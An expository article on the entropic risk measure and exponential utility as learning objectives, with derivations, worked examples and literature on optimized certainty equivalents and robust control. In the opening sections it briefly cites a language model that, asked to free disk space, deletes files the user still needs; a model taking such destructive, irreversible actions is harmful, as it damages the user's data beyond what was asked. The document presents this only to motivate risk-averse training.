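# Entropic risk and exponential utility as a learning objective

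## Average reward, utility and the certainty equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions. The usual aim is the highest reward on average. The entropic objective puts another quantity in place of the average. For a random reward X it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a number that somebody has to choose. Near β = 0 the formula comes down to the plain average. With a negative β the bad outcomes pull the value below the average, and with a positive β the good ones push it above. Howard and Matheson brought the idea into sequential decision-making in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Half a century later Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, used it to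 train language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to operate software tools with fewer accidents.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't change these probabilities. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, test their method on a shop that sells a single product, for which demand is random. The state is the number of items in stock, the action is how many more to order, and the reward is the income from sales minus the costs of storage and ordering. A policy is a rule for picking actions, such as filling the stock up to eight whenever it falls to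 three or below. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run.

If the run has no fixed end, that sum can grow without limit, so researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 10. Discounting accounts for delay but not for uncertainty, which β accounts for.

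A shopkeeper who always follows the same policy still can't know what the return will be, because demand varies. Every policy therefore has a probability distribution of returns, and ordinary reinforcement learning ranks these distributions by their averages alone. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the sure payment. The average is a good guide for someone who plays the lottery thousands of times and pools the winnings, but a poor one for someone who plays once or cannot carry on after a loss. Dong and colleagues consider a case of the second kind, in which a language model asked to free up disk space deletes files that the user still needs. This shortcut usually works, but when it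 fails, the damage may be permanent.

In a simple example with the same structure, the safe action gives a reward of 7, while the risky action gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The risky action's mean reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. Anyone who maximizes average reward always takes the risky action, and one time in ten receives 17 less than the safe action would have given.

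### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s, averages the utility of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. A utility function u scores how good each outcome is, and the decision maker picks the action with the highest average score, E[u(X)]. If u is concave, each further unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, and the decision maker is risk-averse. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a choice between a sure $900,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble is worth $100,000 more on average, but most people would take the sure sum. One reason is that $2,000,000 is better than $900,000 but less than twice as good.

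An expected utility has no natural unit and means little except beside another one. The certainty equivalent converts it back into reward. It is the sure amount C that the decision maker values as highly as the gamble:

u(C) = E[u(X)].

Since u is increasing, C and expected utility rank actions in the same order. If u is strictly concave, Jensen's inequality implies that C is below the mean unless X is constant. The difference, E[X] − C, is the risk premium, which is how much average reward the decision maker would give up to remove the uncertainty.

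### The exponential case

Exponential utility is the function

u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a,

with a > 0 for a risk-averse decision maker. Its slope at zero is 1, so small gains and losses count at roughly face value. Large losses count for far more. At a = 0.1 a gain of 10 scores 6.3 and a loss of 10 scores −17.2.

Putting this function into the definition of the certainty equivalent gives

(1 − exp(−aC))/a = E[(1 − exp(−aX))/a].

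The constants on both sides cancel, which leaves

exp(−aC) = E[exp(−aX)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by −a gives

C = −(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)],

and with β = −a this is (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], the entropic value. Dong and colleagues start from the utility −exp(βx) and arrive at the same formula, because adding a constant to a utility, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the certainty equivalent alone. The algebra also goes through for negative a. The utility curve then bends upward and the decision maker is risk-seeking.

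Expected utility theory gives no particular reason to choose an exponential utility, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz attribute its wide use in sequential problems mainly to its mathematical tractability. It does have a distinctive property, constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the decision maker's attitude to a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth. The entropic value also belongs to a larger family of measures, the optimized certainty equivalents.

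For the risky action at a = 0.1, E[exp(−aX)] is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.603, so the certainty equivalent is −10 × log 0.603 = 5.06. The safe action's reward is certain, so its certainty equivalent is 7. The risky action's average reward is 1 higher than the safe action's, but subtracting its risk premium of 2.94 makes its certainty equivalent 1.94 lower.

Dong and colleagues treat a choice of this form as a decision about insurance. The best possible outcome is 10, and the safe action gives up 3 of it to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The average loss from that risk is 2, so someone maximizing the mean would not pay 3, while someone with a = 0.1 would pay up to 4.94. Averages go wrong here because the harm is rare. If it were certain, both would pay up to the full 20.

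For a single choice, the program could receive u(X) as its reward and keep maximizing the average. This does not work over many steps, because the utility applies to the whole return, the rewards arrive one at a time, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. A theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the return under the other. Except in trivial cases, therefore, no set of per-step rewards can add up to the exponential utility of the original return. Such rewards can exist for particular environments, since the theorem covers all sequences and most environments allow only some of them. But designing them would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and they would no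 longer produce the same behavior in a different one. The objective therefore needs to change, while the rewards stay as they are.

### Signs

For a reward X that the decision maker wants to be large, a negative β means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality and a positive β means risk seeking. For risk aversion, the positive number a = −β is easier to work with. Some fields work with losses, L = −X, and use the entropic risk, (1/a) log E[exp(aL)], which the decision maker wants to be small. It equals minus the entropic value. In the example at a = 0.1, the entropic risk is −5.06 for the risky action and −7 for the safe one, so the decision maker still prefers the safe one.

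Papers differ in their sign conventions, notation and terminology. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use a negative β for risk aversion, as do Marthe and colleagues and Dong and colleagues. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula as −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], so their risk-averse agents have a positive β. They note that there is no consensus on the sign and that theirs is common in actuarial work. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same convention. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use γ for risk aversion and β for the discount factor, the reverse of the usual letters. They also call the quantity to be maximized the "entropic risk measure", though they note that the name properly belongs to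 the negative of that quantity. The quickest way to identify a paper's convention is to put a gamble into its formula and see whether the result is above or below the mean.

When β is negative, the better action has the smaller E[exp(βX)], because the entropic value divides the logarithm of this expectation by β. At β = −0.1, for example, the expectation is 0.603 for the risky action and 0.497 for the safe one, so the safe action is better. Marthe and colleagues therefore maximize sign(β) E[exp(βX)], which ranks policies exactly as the entropic value does. Jonnalagadda and colleagues warn of the same reversal in algorithms that store β times the value, where choosing the largest stored number selects the worst action if β is negative.

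### From the worst outcome to the best

The entropic value never falls as β rises. Marthe and colleagues give its limits for a reward with bounded outcomes: the worst outcome as β goes to minus infinity, the mean as β goes to zero, and the best outcome as β goes to plus infinity. The formula divides by zero at β = 0, so papers define the value there as the mean.

In the example, when a is large, the term 0.1 × exp(10a) dominates the average, and the entropic value is close to −10 + 2.3/a, where 2.3 is −log 0.1. This gives −7.70 at a = 1 and −9.77 at a = 10. The probability of the bad outcome affects only the 2.3, so its influence shrinks as a grows. In the limit, a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a one-in-ten disaster, which is more caution than almost anyone wants. On the risk-seeking side, β = 1 gives 9.89, close to the best outcome of 10.

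For β near zero there is a useful approximation. Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm to second order in β, and dividing by β, gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var(X).

A slightly risk-averse decision maker therefore subtracts a/2 times the variance from the mean. Marthe and colleagues note that this formula is exact if X is normally distributed. Otherwise, the error is of order β². For the risky action, the formula gives 8 − 18a.

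| Risk aversion a | Entropic value of risky action | Mean-variance approximation | Better action by entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | risky |
| 0.01 | 7.81 | 7.82 | risky |
| 0.05 | 6.83 | 7.10 | safe |
| 0.1 | 5.06 | 6.20 | safe |
| 1 | −7.70 | −10.00 | safe |

The entropic value of the risky action drops to 7 and the choice flips near a = 0.044. That threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were 100 times as large, as when dollars are converted to cents, the choice would flip near 0.00044. Marthe and colleagues list this dependence on units, and the difficulty of choosing β in general, among the measure's practical drawbacks.

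At a = 0.01 the approximation is nearly perfect. At a = 0.05 it gives the wrong choice of action, because it doesn't switch actions until a = 1/18, or about 0.056. At a = 0.1 it gives 6.2, while the true value is 5.06. Beyond a = 1, its value for the risky action is below −10, the worst possible outcome.

The variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, which makes the approximation inaccurate for lopsided distributions. Take a third action that pays 6 with probability 0.9 and 26 with probability 0.1. It mirrors the risky action, with the same mean of 8 and the same variance of 36, so the approximation also gives it 6.2 at a = 0.1. Its entropic value is 6.90, against 5.06 for the risky action. The next term of the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the distribution is, lowers the estimate for the risky action by 0.96, to 5.24. Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue on these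 grounds that mean-variance methods in effect describe the limit of zero risk aversion, and that at moderate risk aversion they fail to produce policies that differ in kind from risk-neutral ones. The example supports the first claim. The second seems too strong as a general claim, because the approximation does eventually switch to the safe action, though at a higher risk aversion than it should.

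## How the entropic risk arises as an optimized certainty equivalent

The formula (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] takes the logarithm of an average, which makes it awkward to estimate from a few samples at a time. An equivalent form puts the average on the outside and adds one extra number to optimize. This form comes from the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE), which Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced in 1986 as a decision criterion. *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) later showed that the OCE generates a wide family of risk measures.

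### Settling part of a loss in advance

For a random loss L, the OCE is

inf over λ of { λ + E[φ(L − λ)] }.

"Inf", short for infimum, is the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches as λ ranges over all real numbers. In *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, Lee, Park and Shin (2020) call φ the disutility function. φ must be convex and nondecreasing, with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. If φ has a kink at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side.

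Ben-Tal and Teboulle read the formula as a decision about when to pay. Someone who owes an uncertain amount L pays λ now, at face value, and settles the remaining L − λ later. The remainder costs φ(L − λ), where each unit still owed costs at least one unit and each unit overpaid returns at most one. The OCE is the lowest expected total cost the payer can achieve. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz apply the same idea to an uncertain income X. The decision maker consumes η today, and the present value of X is the highest possible value of η + E[u(X − η)]. With φ(t) = −u(−t), this is minus the OCE of the loss −X.

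The slope condition keeps the scale honest. A convex function with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero never drops below the line t. For a sure loss c, the total cost is therefore at least λ + (c − λ) = c, and paying λ = c achieves it. The same inequality puts the OCE of any random loss at or above its mean. Lee and colleagues make this visible by splitting off the mean:

OCE = E[L] + inf over λ of E[φ(L − λ) − (L − λ)].

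The function φ(t) − t is convex with its minimum at zero. An OCE is therefore the average loss plus a penalty for how far the loss spreads around the best choice of λ.

### Inserting the exponential

Now take

φ(t) = (exp(at) − 1)/a, with a > 0.

This is exponential utility with both signs reversed, −u(−t), and it meets all the conditions. The total cost becomes

λ + (E[exp(a(L − λ))] − 1)/a.

Its derivative in λ is 1 − E[exp(a(L − λ))]. The cost is convex in λ, so it is lowest where the derivative is zero:

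E[exp(a(L − λ))] = 1.

Since λ is not random, exp(−aλ) comes out of the expectation, which leaves exp(aλ) = E[exp(aL)]. Hence

λ* = (1/a) log E[exp(aL)].

The best advance payment, λ*, is already the entropic risk, but the OCE is the total cost. The first-order condition makes the expectation in the total cost equal to 1, so the second term is (1 − 1)/a = 0 and the total cost is λ* itself.

In the running example, the risky action has a loss of −10 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. At a = 0.1, the total cost is −4.58 for λ = −8 and −3.97 for λ = 0. It is lowest at λ = −5.06, where it also equals −5.06. In terms of income, the decision maker draws 5.06 in advance, leaving a gain of 4.94 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 15.06 with probability 0.1. The expected exponential utility of this remainder is zero.

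For most disutility functions, the best λ and the OCE differ. In *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026) identify the best λ with another financial risk measure, the utility-based shortfall risk. This is the smallest amount that must be subtracted from the loss to bring an expected penalty down to a set threshold. For an OCE, the penalty is φ′, the slope of φ, and the threshold is 1. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) notes that the penalty exp(ax) with threshold 1 gives the entropic risk, which agrees with the first-order condition above.

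The OCE also coincides here with minus the ordinary certainty equivalent, and the reason lies in an equation that the exponential satisfies:

φ′(t) = 1 + aφ(t).

At the optimal λ, the slope φ′(L − λ) averages 1. An ordinary certainty equivalent compares utilities, so its condition is on the function's values. By the equation above, the slope averages 1 exactly when the penalty averages 0, so the two conditions agree. The only other function with φ(0) = 0 that satisfies such an equation is φ(t) = t, the case a = 0.

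The two certainty equivalents can differ for other utilities, such as a u that halves gains and doubles losses. The risky action's expected utility is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which is the utility of a sure 5, so its ordinary certainty equivalent is 5. Its optimized certainty equivalent is 6, because the best plan is to draw 10 now and accept a one-in-ten chance of owing 20, which reduces expected utility by 0.1 × 40 = 4.

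### Other disutility functions

Different choices of φ give other familiar measures. The last column of the table shows the value of each for the risky action, with a = 0.1 and α = 0.2. CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases.

| Measure | φ(t) | Best λ | OCE of the risky action's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | any | −8 |
| Mean-variance | t + (a/2)t² | the mean loss | −6.20 |
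| Entropic risk | (exp(at) − 1)/a | the entropic risk | −5.06 |
| CVaR | max(t, 0)/α | the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α | 0 |

The safe action scores −7 in every row, so only the mean favors the risky one. CVaR gives no credit for exceeding λ and applies a penalty of 1/α, here 5, to each unit of shortfall below it. It therefore ignores all differences among outcomes better than λ. With the exponential, every outcome counts, and the penalty for each additional unit of loss keeps growing.

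Mean-variance does not quite belong in the table because its function, φ(t) = t + (a/2)t², is decreasing below t = −1/a. Lee and colleagues and Gupte and colleagues both list it as an example, although their definitions require a nondecreasing function and so exclude it unless the losses stay within a range where the slope is positive. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) reserves the name "standard OCE" for nondecreasing φ and counts mean-variance as a nonstandard OCE. The decreasing part of φ is why the mean-variance value of the risky action falls below its worst outcome once a exceeds 1. One repair is the monotone mean-variance measure, which keeps φ constant below t = −1/a.

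### Inverting the OCE for risk-seeking learning

Some machine-learning methods deliberately favor examples on which the model already does well. Lee and colleagues cite a method for data with wrong labels, in which two models train side by side and each passes the other only the examples with the lowest losses. To describe such methods they define the inverted OCE,

sup over λ of { λ − E[φ(λ − L)] },

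where sup is the highest value instead of the lowest. It equals minus the OCE of −L. With the φ of CVaR and α = k/n, it is the average of the k smallest losses among n. With the exponential φ, it is

−(1/a) log E[exp(−aL)],

which is minus the entropic value at β = a, so the decision maker is risk-seeking. For the risky action at a = 0.1 it gives −9.10. Lee and colleagues prove that the inverted OCE never exceeds the mean and the mean never exceeds the OCE, and here the order is −9.10, −8, −5.06.

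They also ask how much a single bad example can distort these measures. The influence function answers this by adding a tiny share of data with loss ℓ and measuring the rate at which the result moves. For the mean the rate is ℓ − E[L], which has no upper limit. For the inverted entropic risk it is

(1/a)(1 − exp(−aℓ)/E[exp(−aL)]),

which stays below 1/a however large ℓ becomes. The same calculation for the ordinary entropic risk gives a rate that grows like exp(aℓ), so one mislabeled example can dominate a risk-averse objective. Lee and colleagues offer the bound as a partial explanation of why training on low-loss examples copes well with wrong labels. But a correctly labeled example that is merely rare or difficult also has a large loss, and the inverted measure discounts it just as heavily.

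### Learning λ together with the model

Suppose now that L depends on the parameters θ of a model, and that training should lower its entropic risk. *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes out the gradient, which without any further penalty terms is a ratio of two expectations:

E[exp(aL)∇L] / E[exp(aL)].

Training normally estimates gradients from small random batches. This gradient is a ratio of averages, and the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages, so a batch estimate of it is biased.

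In the example, with a batch of one, (1/a) log exp(aL) is L, so averaging over batches gives the mean, −8, and all the risk aversion disappears. With batches of two the average is −7.22, which still makes the risky action look better than the safe one at −7. Batches of four give −6.45, still below the true value of −5.06. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, note that removing this kind of bias can take a much larger batch.

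The OCE form avoids the problem by treating λ as one more parameter. The task becomes to minimize

E[λ + φ(L − λ)]

over θ and λ together. The expectation is now on the outside, so even a single sample gives an unbiased gradient of this joint objective:

- for θ, exp(a(L − λ))∇L;
- for λ, 1 − exp(a(L − λ)).

A sample raises λ if its loss is above λ and lowers it if its loss is below. The factor exp(a(L − λ)) weights each sample's contribution to the model's gradient. At λ = −5.06, the weight is 0.61 for the risky action's good outcome and 4.51 for its bad one. If L is convex in θ, the joint objective is convex in θ and λ.

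An inaccurate λ changes the length of the expected gradient step for θ but not its direction, because the expected gradient equals the true gradient of the entropic risk multiplied by exp(a(λ* − λ)). Only the exponential has this property. For a general OCE, Hu (2025) derives the gradient E[φ′(L − λ*)∇L] in *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management*, and this gradient requires the best λ. He also shows that, under suitable conditions, the error in estimating an OCE from n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Gupte and colleagues first estimate λ by a bisection search on the samples, then use it to compute the OCE and its gradient.

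The exponential weights bring difficulties of their own. At a = 1, with λ still at 0, the risky action's bad outcome has a weight of exp(10), about 22,000. Larger losses can overflow the computer's number format. Gladin and colleagues therefore replace exp(s) − 1, where s = a(L − λ), by

(1/ρ) log(1 + ρ exp(s)) − 1,

with ρ between 0 and 1. For large s this function grows in a straight line, so no weight can exceed 1/ρ. When the objective is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, the approximation falls short of it by at most ρ. The gain in stability has a price, since their convergence bound contains one term proportional to ρ and another proportional to 1/(ρ√N), where N is the number of training steps. A small ρ brings the objective closer to the original but slows the training. The modified function also links two rows of the table, because the entropic risk and CVaR are both limiting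 cases of the family that it generates.

### Convex but not coherent

The entropic risk shares three properties with every standard OCE. It is monotone, meaning that if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is not larger either. It is shift-additive, meaning that adding a sure amount c to the loss adds c to the risk, which follows from adding c to λ as well. It is also convex, so the risk of a blend of two losses is at most the same blend of their risks. For example, at a = 0.1, taking half of each of two independent copies of the risky action raises the entropic value from 5.06 to 6.83.

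A measure with these properties is a convex risk measure. An older and stricter notion, the coherent risk measure, also requires positive homogeneity, so doubling the loss must double the risk. The entropic risk does not have this property. If the risky action pays 20 or −20 instead of 10 or −10, its entropic value at a = 0.1 falls from 5.06 to 1.50, whereas positive homogeneity would require it to double to 10.12. Hu reports Ben-Tal and Teboulle's result that an OCE is coherent only if φ consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. CVaR has that form, as does the utility that halves gains and doubles losses. Whether risk should scale with the size of a position is a question for financial decision theory.

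### What singles the entropic risk out

Among ordinary certainty equivalents, shift-additivity is rare. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, report that essentially only linear and exponential utilities have it. An approximation in their paper suggests why. For a small gamble, the certainty equivalent is close to

E[X] − ½ r(E[X]) Var(X), where r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

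Adding a sure amount to X changes E[X] but not the variance, so the risk premium stays the same only if r is constant. The increasing utilities with constant r are the linear and exponential ones, up to shifting and rescaling. By contrast, under the utility that halves gains and doubles losses, adding 10 to every reward of the risky action raises its ordinary certainty equivalent by 13, from 5 to 18. Positive homogeneity holds only for a different group, the logarithmic and power utilities, and only linear utility belongs to both groups.

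All OCEs are shift-additive, so a different property has to distinguish the entropic risk. Blier-Wong and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper, start with the more general question of which principles lead to an OCE. They imagine two institutions that use the same risk measure and must each take on one of two losses, X and Y, assigned by a fair coin toss. The toss treats both institutions alike but exposes each to the risk of drawing the worse loss. Beforehand, the institutions can agree that whoever draws X will pay an amount t to whoever draws Y, where t can be negative. The Fair-Coin Compensation axiom says that the best such agreement removes the extra risk completely, so that each institution's risk is the average of the risks of X and Y.

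In the running example, let the two losses be those of the risky and the safe action, which have entropic values of 5.06 and 7 at a = 0.1. These values average 6.03, but an uncompensated coin toss between the two actions is worth only 5.98. If the party that draws the risky action receives 0.97 from the other, the toss is worth 6.03 to each.

An OCE always satisfies this axiom, as a single change of variables shows. The formula for the coin toss contains two free numbers, the advance payment λ and the transfer t. Replacing them with a separate advance payment for each loss, λ − t for X and λ + t for Y, splits the minimization into two independent OCE problems. The converse is harder, but Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the axiom characterizes OCEs when combined with two standard axioms, Strong Risk Aversion (spreading out a loss around the same mean never lowers its risk) and Normalization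 (the risk of a sure loss is its amount). Adding monotonicity leaves exactly the standard OCEs. The researchers disclose that ChatGPT suggested a mathematical version of the compensation axiom, which they reworked because it was hard to justify economically.

The axiom excludes some measures that otherwise look reasonable. Value-at-risk, the loss level that only a chosen fraction of cases exceed, fails because it can drop to zero when a coin toss makes a loss less likely. At the 95% level, a loss of 1 with probability 0.0975 gives a value-at-risk of 1. If a coin toss decides whether this risk applies, the probability of the loss halves to about 0.049 and the value-at-risk is 0. An average of two CVaRs at different levels also fails, because the transfer that cancels the extra risk is different for each.

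To reach the entropic risk, Blier-Wong and colleagues add Fair-Coin Independence. If X is less risky than Y, then a coin toss between X and some third loss Z must be less risky than a coin toss between Y and Z. CVaR violates this. Compare a sure loss of 4 with a loss of 10 that has probability 0.1. At α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 4 and 5, so the sure loss is preferable. Now let a coin toss cancel either loss half the time. The CVaRs become 4 and 2.5, and the preference reverses. For the entropic risk, written ρ, the coin toss between X and Z has risk

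(1/a) log(½ exp(aρ(X)) + ½ exp(aρ(Z))),

which rises and falls with ρ(X), so no reversal can occur. The only standard OCEs that satisfy the axiom are the entropic risks and the mean.

This result is closely related to the one on ordinary certainty equivalents. Independence is the characteristic axiom of expected utility, every OCE is shift-additive, and exponential utility is the case in which expected utility and shift-additivity both hold. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove the result differently, using an earlier classification by Embrechts and colleagues, and also mention a characterization by Kupper and Schachermayer based on consistency over time.

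It is less clear how strongly these axioms support using the entropic risk in machine learning. Fair-Coin Compensation concerns institutions that can trade with each other before a coin toss, and a single learning program has no trading partner. Independence carries over more easily, because a learner's outcomes often depend on chance events that are the same whichever action it takes. However, among standard OCEs only the mean satisfies both Independence and positive homogeneity, so choosing the entropic risk means giving up positive homogeneity.

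## Tilted probabilities and the worst-case reading of the formula

The axioms behind the entropic risk take the probabilities of the outcomes as known, but in practice they are usually estimates. The entropic value can also be read as a worst case that allows for errors in these estimates. In this reading, an imaginary opponent distorts the probabilities to lower the average reward, but a penalty that grows with the distortion is added to that average. The entropic value is the lowest total the opponent can reach.

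### What the log-moment-generating function contains

The log-moment-generating function is K(β) = log E[exp(βX)], so the entropic value is K(β)/β. Expanding K in powers of β gives

K(β) = κ₁β + κ₂β²/2 + κ₃β³/6 + κ₄β⁴/24 + …

The coefficients are the cumulants of X. κ₁ is the mean and κ₂ the variance. κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative if the long tail is on the bad side. κ₄ compares the weight of the tails with that of a normal distribution. Dividing by β gives the entropic value:

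κ₁ + κ₂β/2 + κ₃β²/6 + κ₄β³/24 + …

With a negative β, positive odd cumulants raise the value and positive even ones lower it, while negative cumulants do the opposite. The risky action pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its first four cumulants are 8, 36, −576 and 6624. At a = 0.1, the partial sums of the series are 8, 6.20, 5.24 and 4.96, and two further terms bring the total to 5.04, close to the true 5.06. For this action the series converges only while β is within about 0.19 of zero, so at a = 1 adding more terms to the mean-variance approximation would not make it accurate.

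The derivative of K is

K′(β) = E[X exp(βX)] / E[exp(βX)].

This is also a mean of X, but under different probabilities. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each outcome x by exp(βx) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a = 0.1, the risky action's good outcome has weight 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 and its bad outcome has weight 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.603, gives tilted probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The tilted mean is 0.98.

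The second derivative of K is the variance of X under the tilted probabilities. This variance is never negative, so the tilted mean never falls as β rises. Since K(0) = 0, the entropic value K(β)/β is the average of the tilted means between 0 and β, so it never falls either. In the example, the tilted mean drops from 8 to 0.98 as β goes from 0 to −0.1, and its average over that range is 5.06.

Tilting is an old tool in other fields. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) applies it to training losses and lists rare-event simulation and the derivation of Chernoff bounds among its uses. A Chernoff bound gives the entropic value V a concrete meaning, because the probability that X is at or below V − t is at most exp(−at). The outcome −10 lies 15.06 below the entropic value at a = 0.1, so its probability is at most 0.22. At a = 1 the bound is 0.10, which is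 the outcome's exact probability.

### The duality and its proof

The opponent's fee depends on the KL divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log(q(X)/p(X))],

where q and p are the probabilities under Q and P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, because log t is below t − 1 except at t = 1. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out, it is infinite. It isn't symmetric: the divergence of the tilted distribution from the original is 0.408 in the example, and that of the original from the tilted one is 0.294.

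The duality, which mathematicians call the Donsker–Varadhan formula and physicists the Gibbs variational principle, holds for any a > 0:

−(1/a) log E_P[exp(−aX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/a) KL(Q, P) }.

For the proof, let Z = E_P[exp(−aX)] and let Q* be the tilted distribution, so that q*(x) = p(x) exp(−ax)/Z. For any Q with a finite divergence from P,

log(q/p) = log(q/q*) + log(q*/p) = log(q/q*) − ax − log Z.

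Averaging both sides under Q gives

KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Q*) − a E_Q[X] − log Z.

Dividing by a and rearranging,

E_Q[X] + (1/a) KL(Q, P) = −(1/a) log Z + (1/a) KL(Q, Q*).

The first term on the right is the entropic value and does not depend on Q. The last term is never negative and is zero only if Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore the entropic value, and only the tilted distribution reaches it.

For the risky action at a = 0.1, the opponent's choices look like this:

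| Probability of the bad outcome under Q | Mean under Q | Fee, (1/a) KL(Q, P) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no distortion) | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.30 | 4.00 | 1.54 | 5.54 |
| 0.45 (tilted) | 0.98 | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| 0.60 | −2.00 | 7.51 | 5.51 |
| 1.00 | −10.00 | 23.03 | 13.03 |

The first row, where Q = P, shows that the risk premium of 2.94 is (1/a) KL(P, Q*). The last row explains the term 2.3/a in the entropic value at high risk aversion. This term is the penalty for making a one-in-ten outcome certain, since log 10 is 2.3.

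When β is positive, the minimum becomes a maximum, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) explains. A risk-seeking agent maximizes as if a helper, rather than an opponent, were distorting the probabilities, with (1/β) KL(Q, P) subtracted as a penalty for the distortion. At β = 0.1, the probability of the bad outcome drops from 0.10 to 0.015 and the value is 9.10. Some deep reinforcement learning methods base their value estimates on this duality.

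Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, citing Ben-Tal and Teboulle, report that every optimized certainty equivalent has a similar form, with some other divergence in place of KL. For CVaR, the opponent faces no penalty but can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. At α = 0.2, it can raise the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which brings the mean to 0, equal to the CVaR calculated earlier.

### Doubt about the model

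Economists reached this formula through doubts about their own models. In 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences, under which a decision maker with a best guess P ranks actions by

min over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + θ KL(Q, P) }.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011), θ measures how much the decision maker trusts their guess at the probabilities, and an opponent called "Nature" incurs a penalty for distorting that guess. With u(x) = x and θ = 1/a, the criterion is the entropic value. A small a makes the penalty large, which corresponds to trusting the guess. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) traces the idea back to a criterion that Jacobson introduced in control theory in 1973.

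The opponent can also have a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate several such two-player games. With a KL budget of 0.408, the opponent again raises the bad outcome's probability to 0.45, but there is no penalty to add back, so the action is worth only 0.98. This is the idea behind entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), used in finance. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that 1/a then acts as the Lagrange multiplier on the budget.

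This reading helps somewhat in choosing a. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would mistake the distorted model for the original or the reverse. After ten plays of the risky action, a test to distinguish bad-outcome probabilities of 0.10 and 0.45 has an error rate of about 8%. After fifty plays, the rate is well under 1%. Someone who has watched fifty plays therefore has little reason to fear a distortion this large, and would need an actual dislike of risk to justify a = 0.1.

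It may not be possible to tell from behavior alone which of the two motives is at work. Strzalecki points out that, if all the uncertainty is of one kind, multiplier preferences produce the same choices as ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function. Telling them apart requires a comparison like Daniel Ellsberg's, between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix. A decision maker with u(x) = x and a = 0.1 might consider both colors equally likely in either urn. To them, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 5 on the known urn, because its odds are not in doubt, but 3.80 on the unknown urn. An entropic objective in machine learning usually treats the known probabilities of a fair die and badly estimated probabilities alike.

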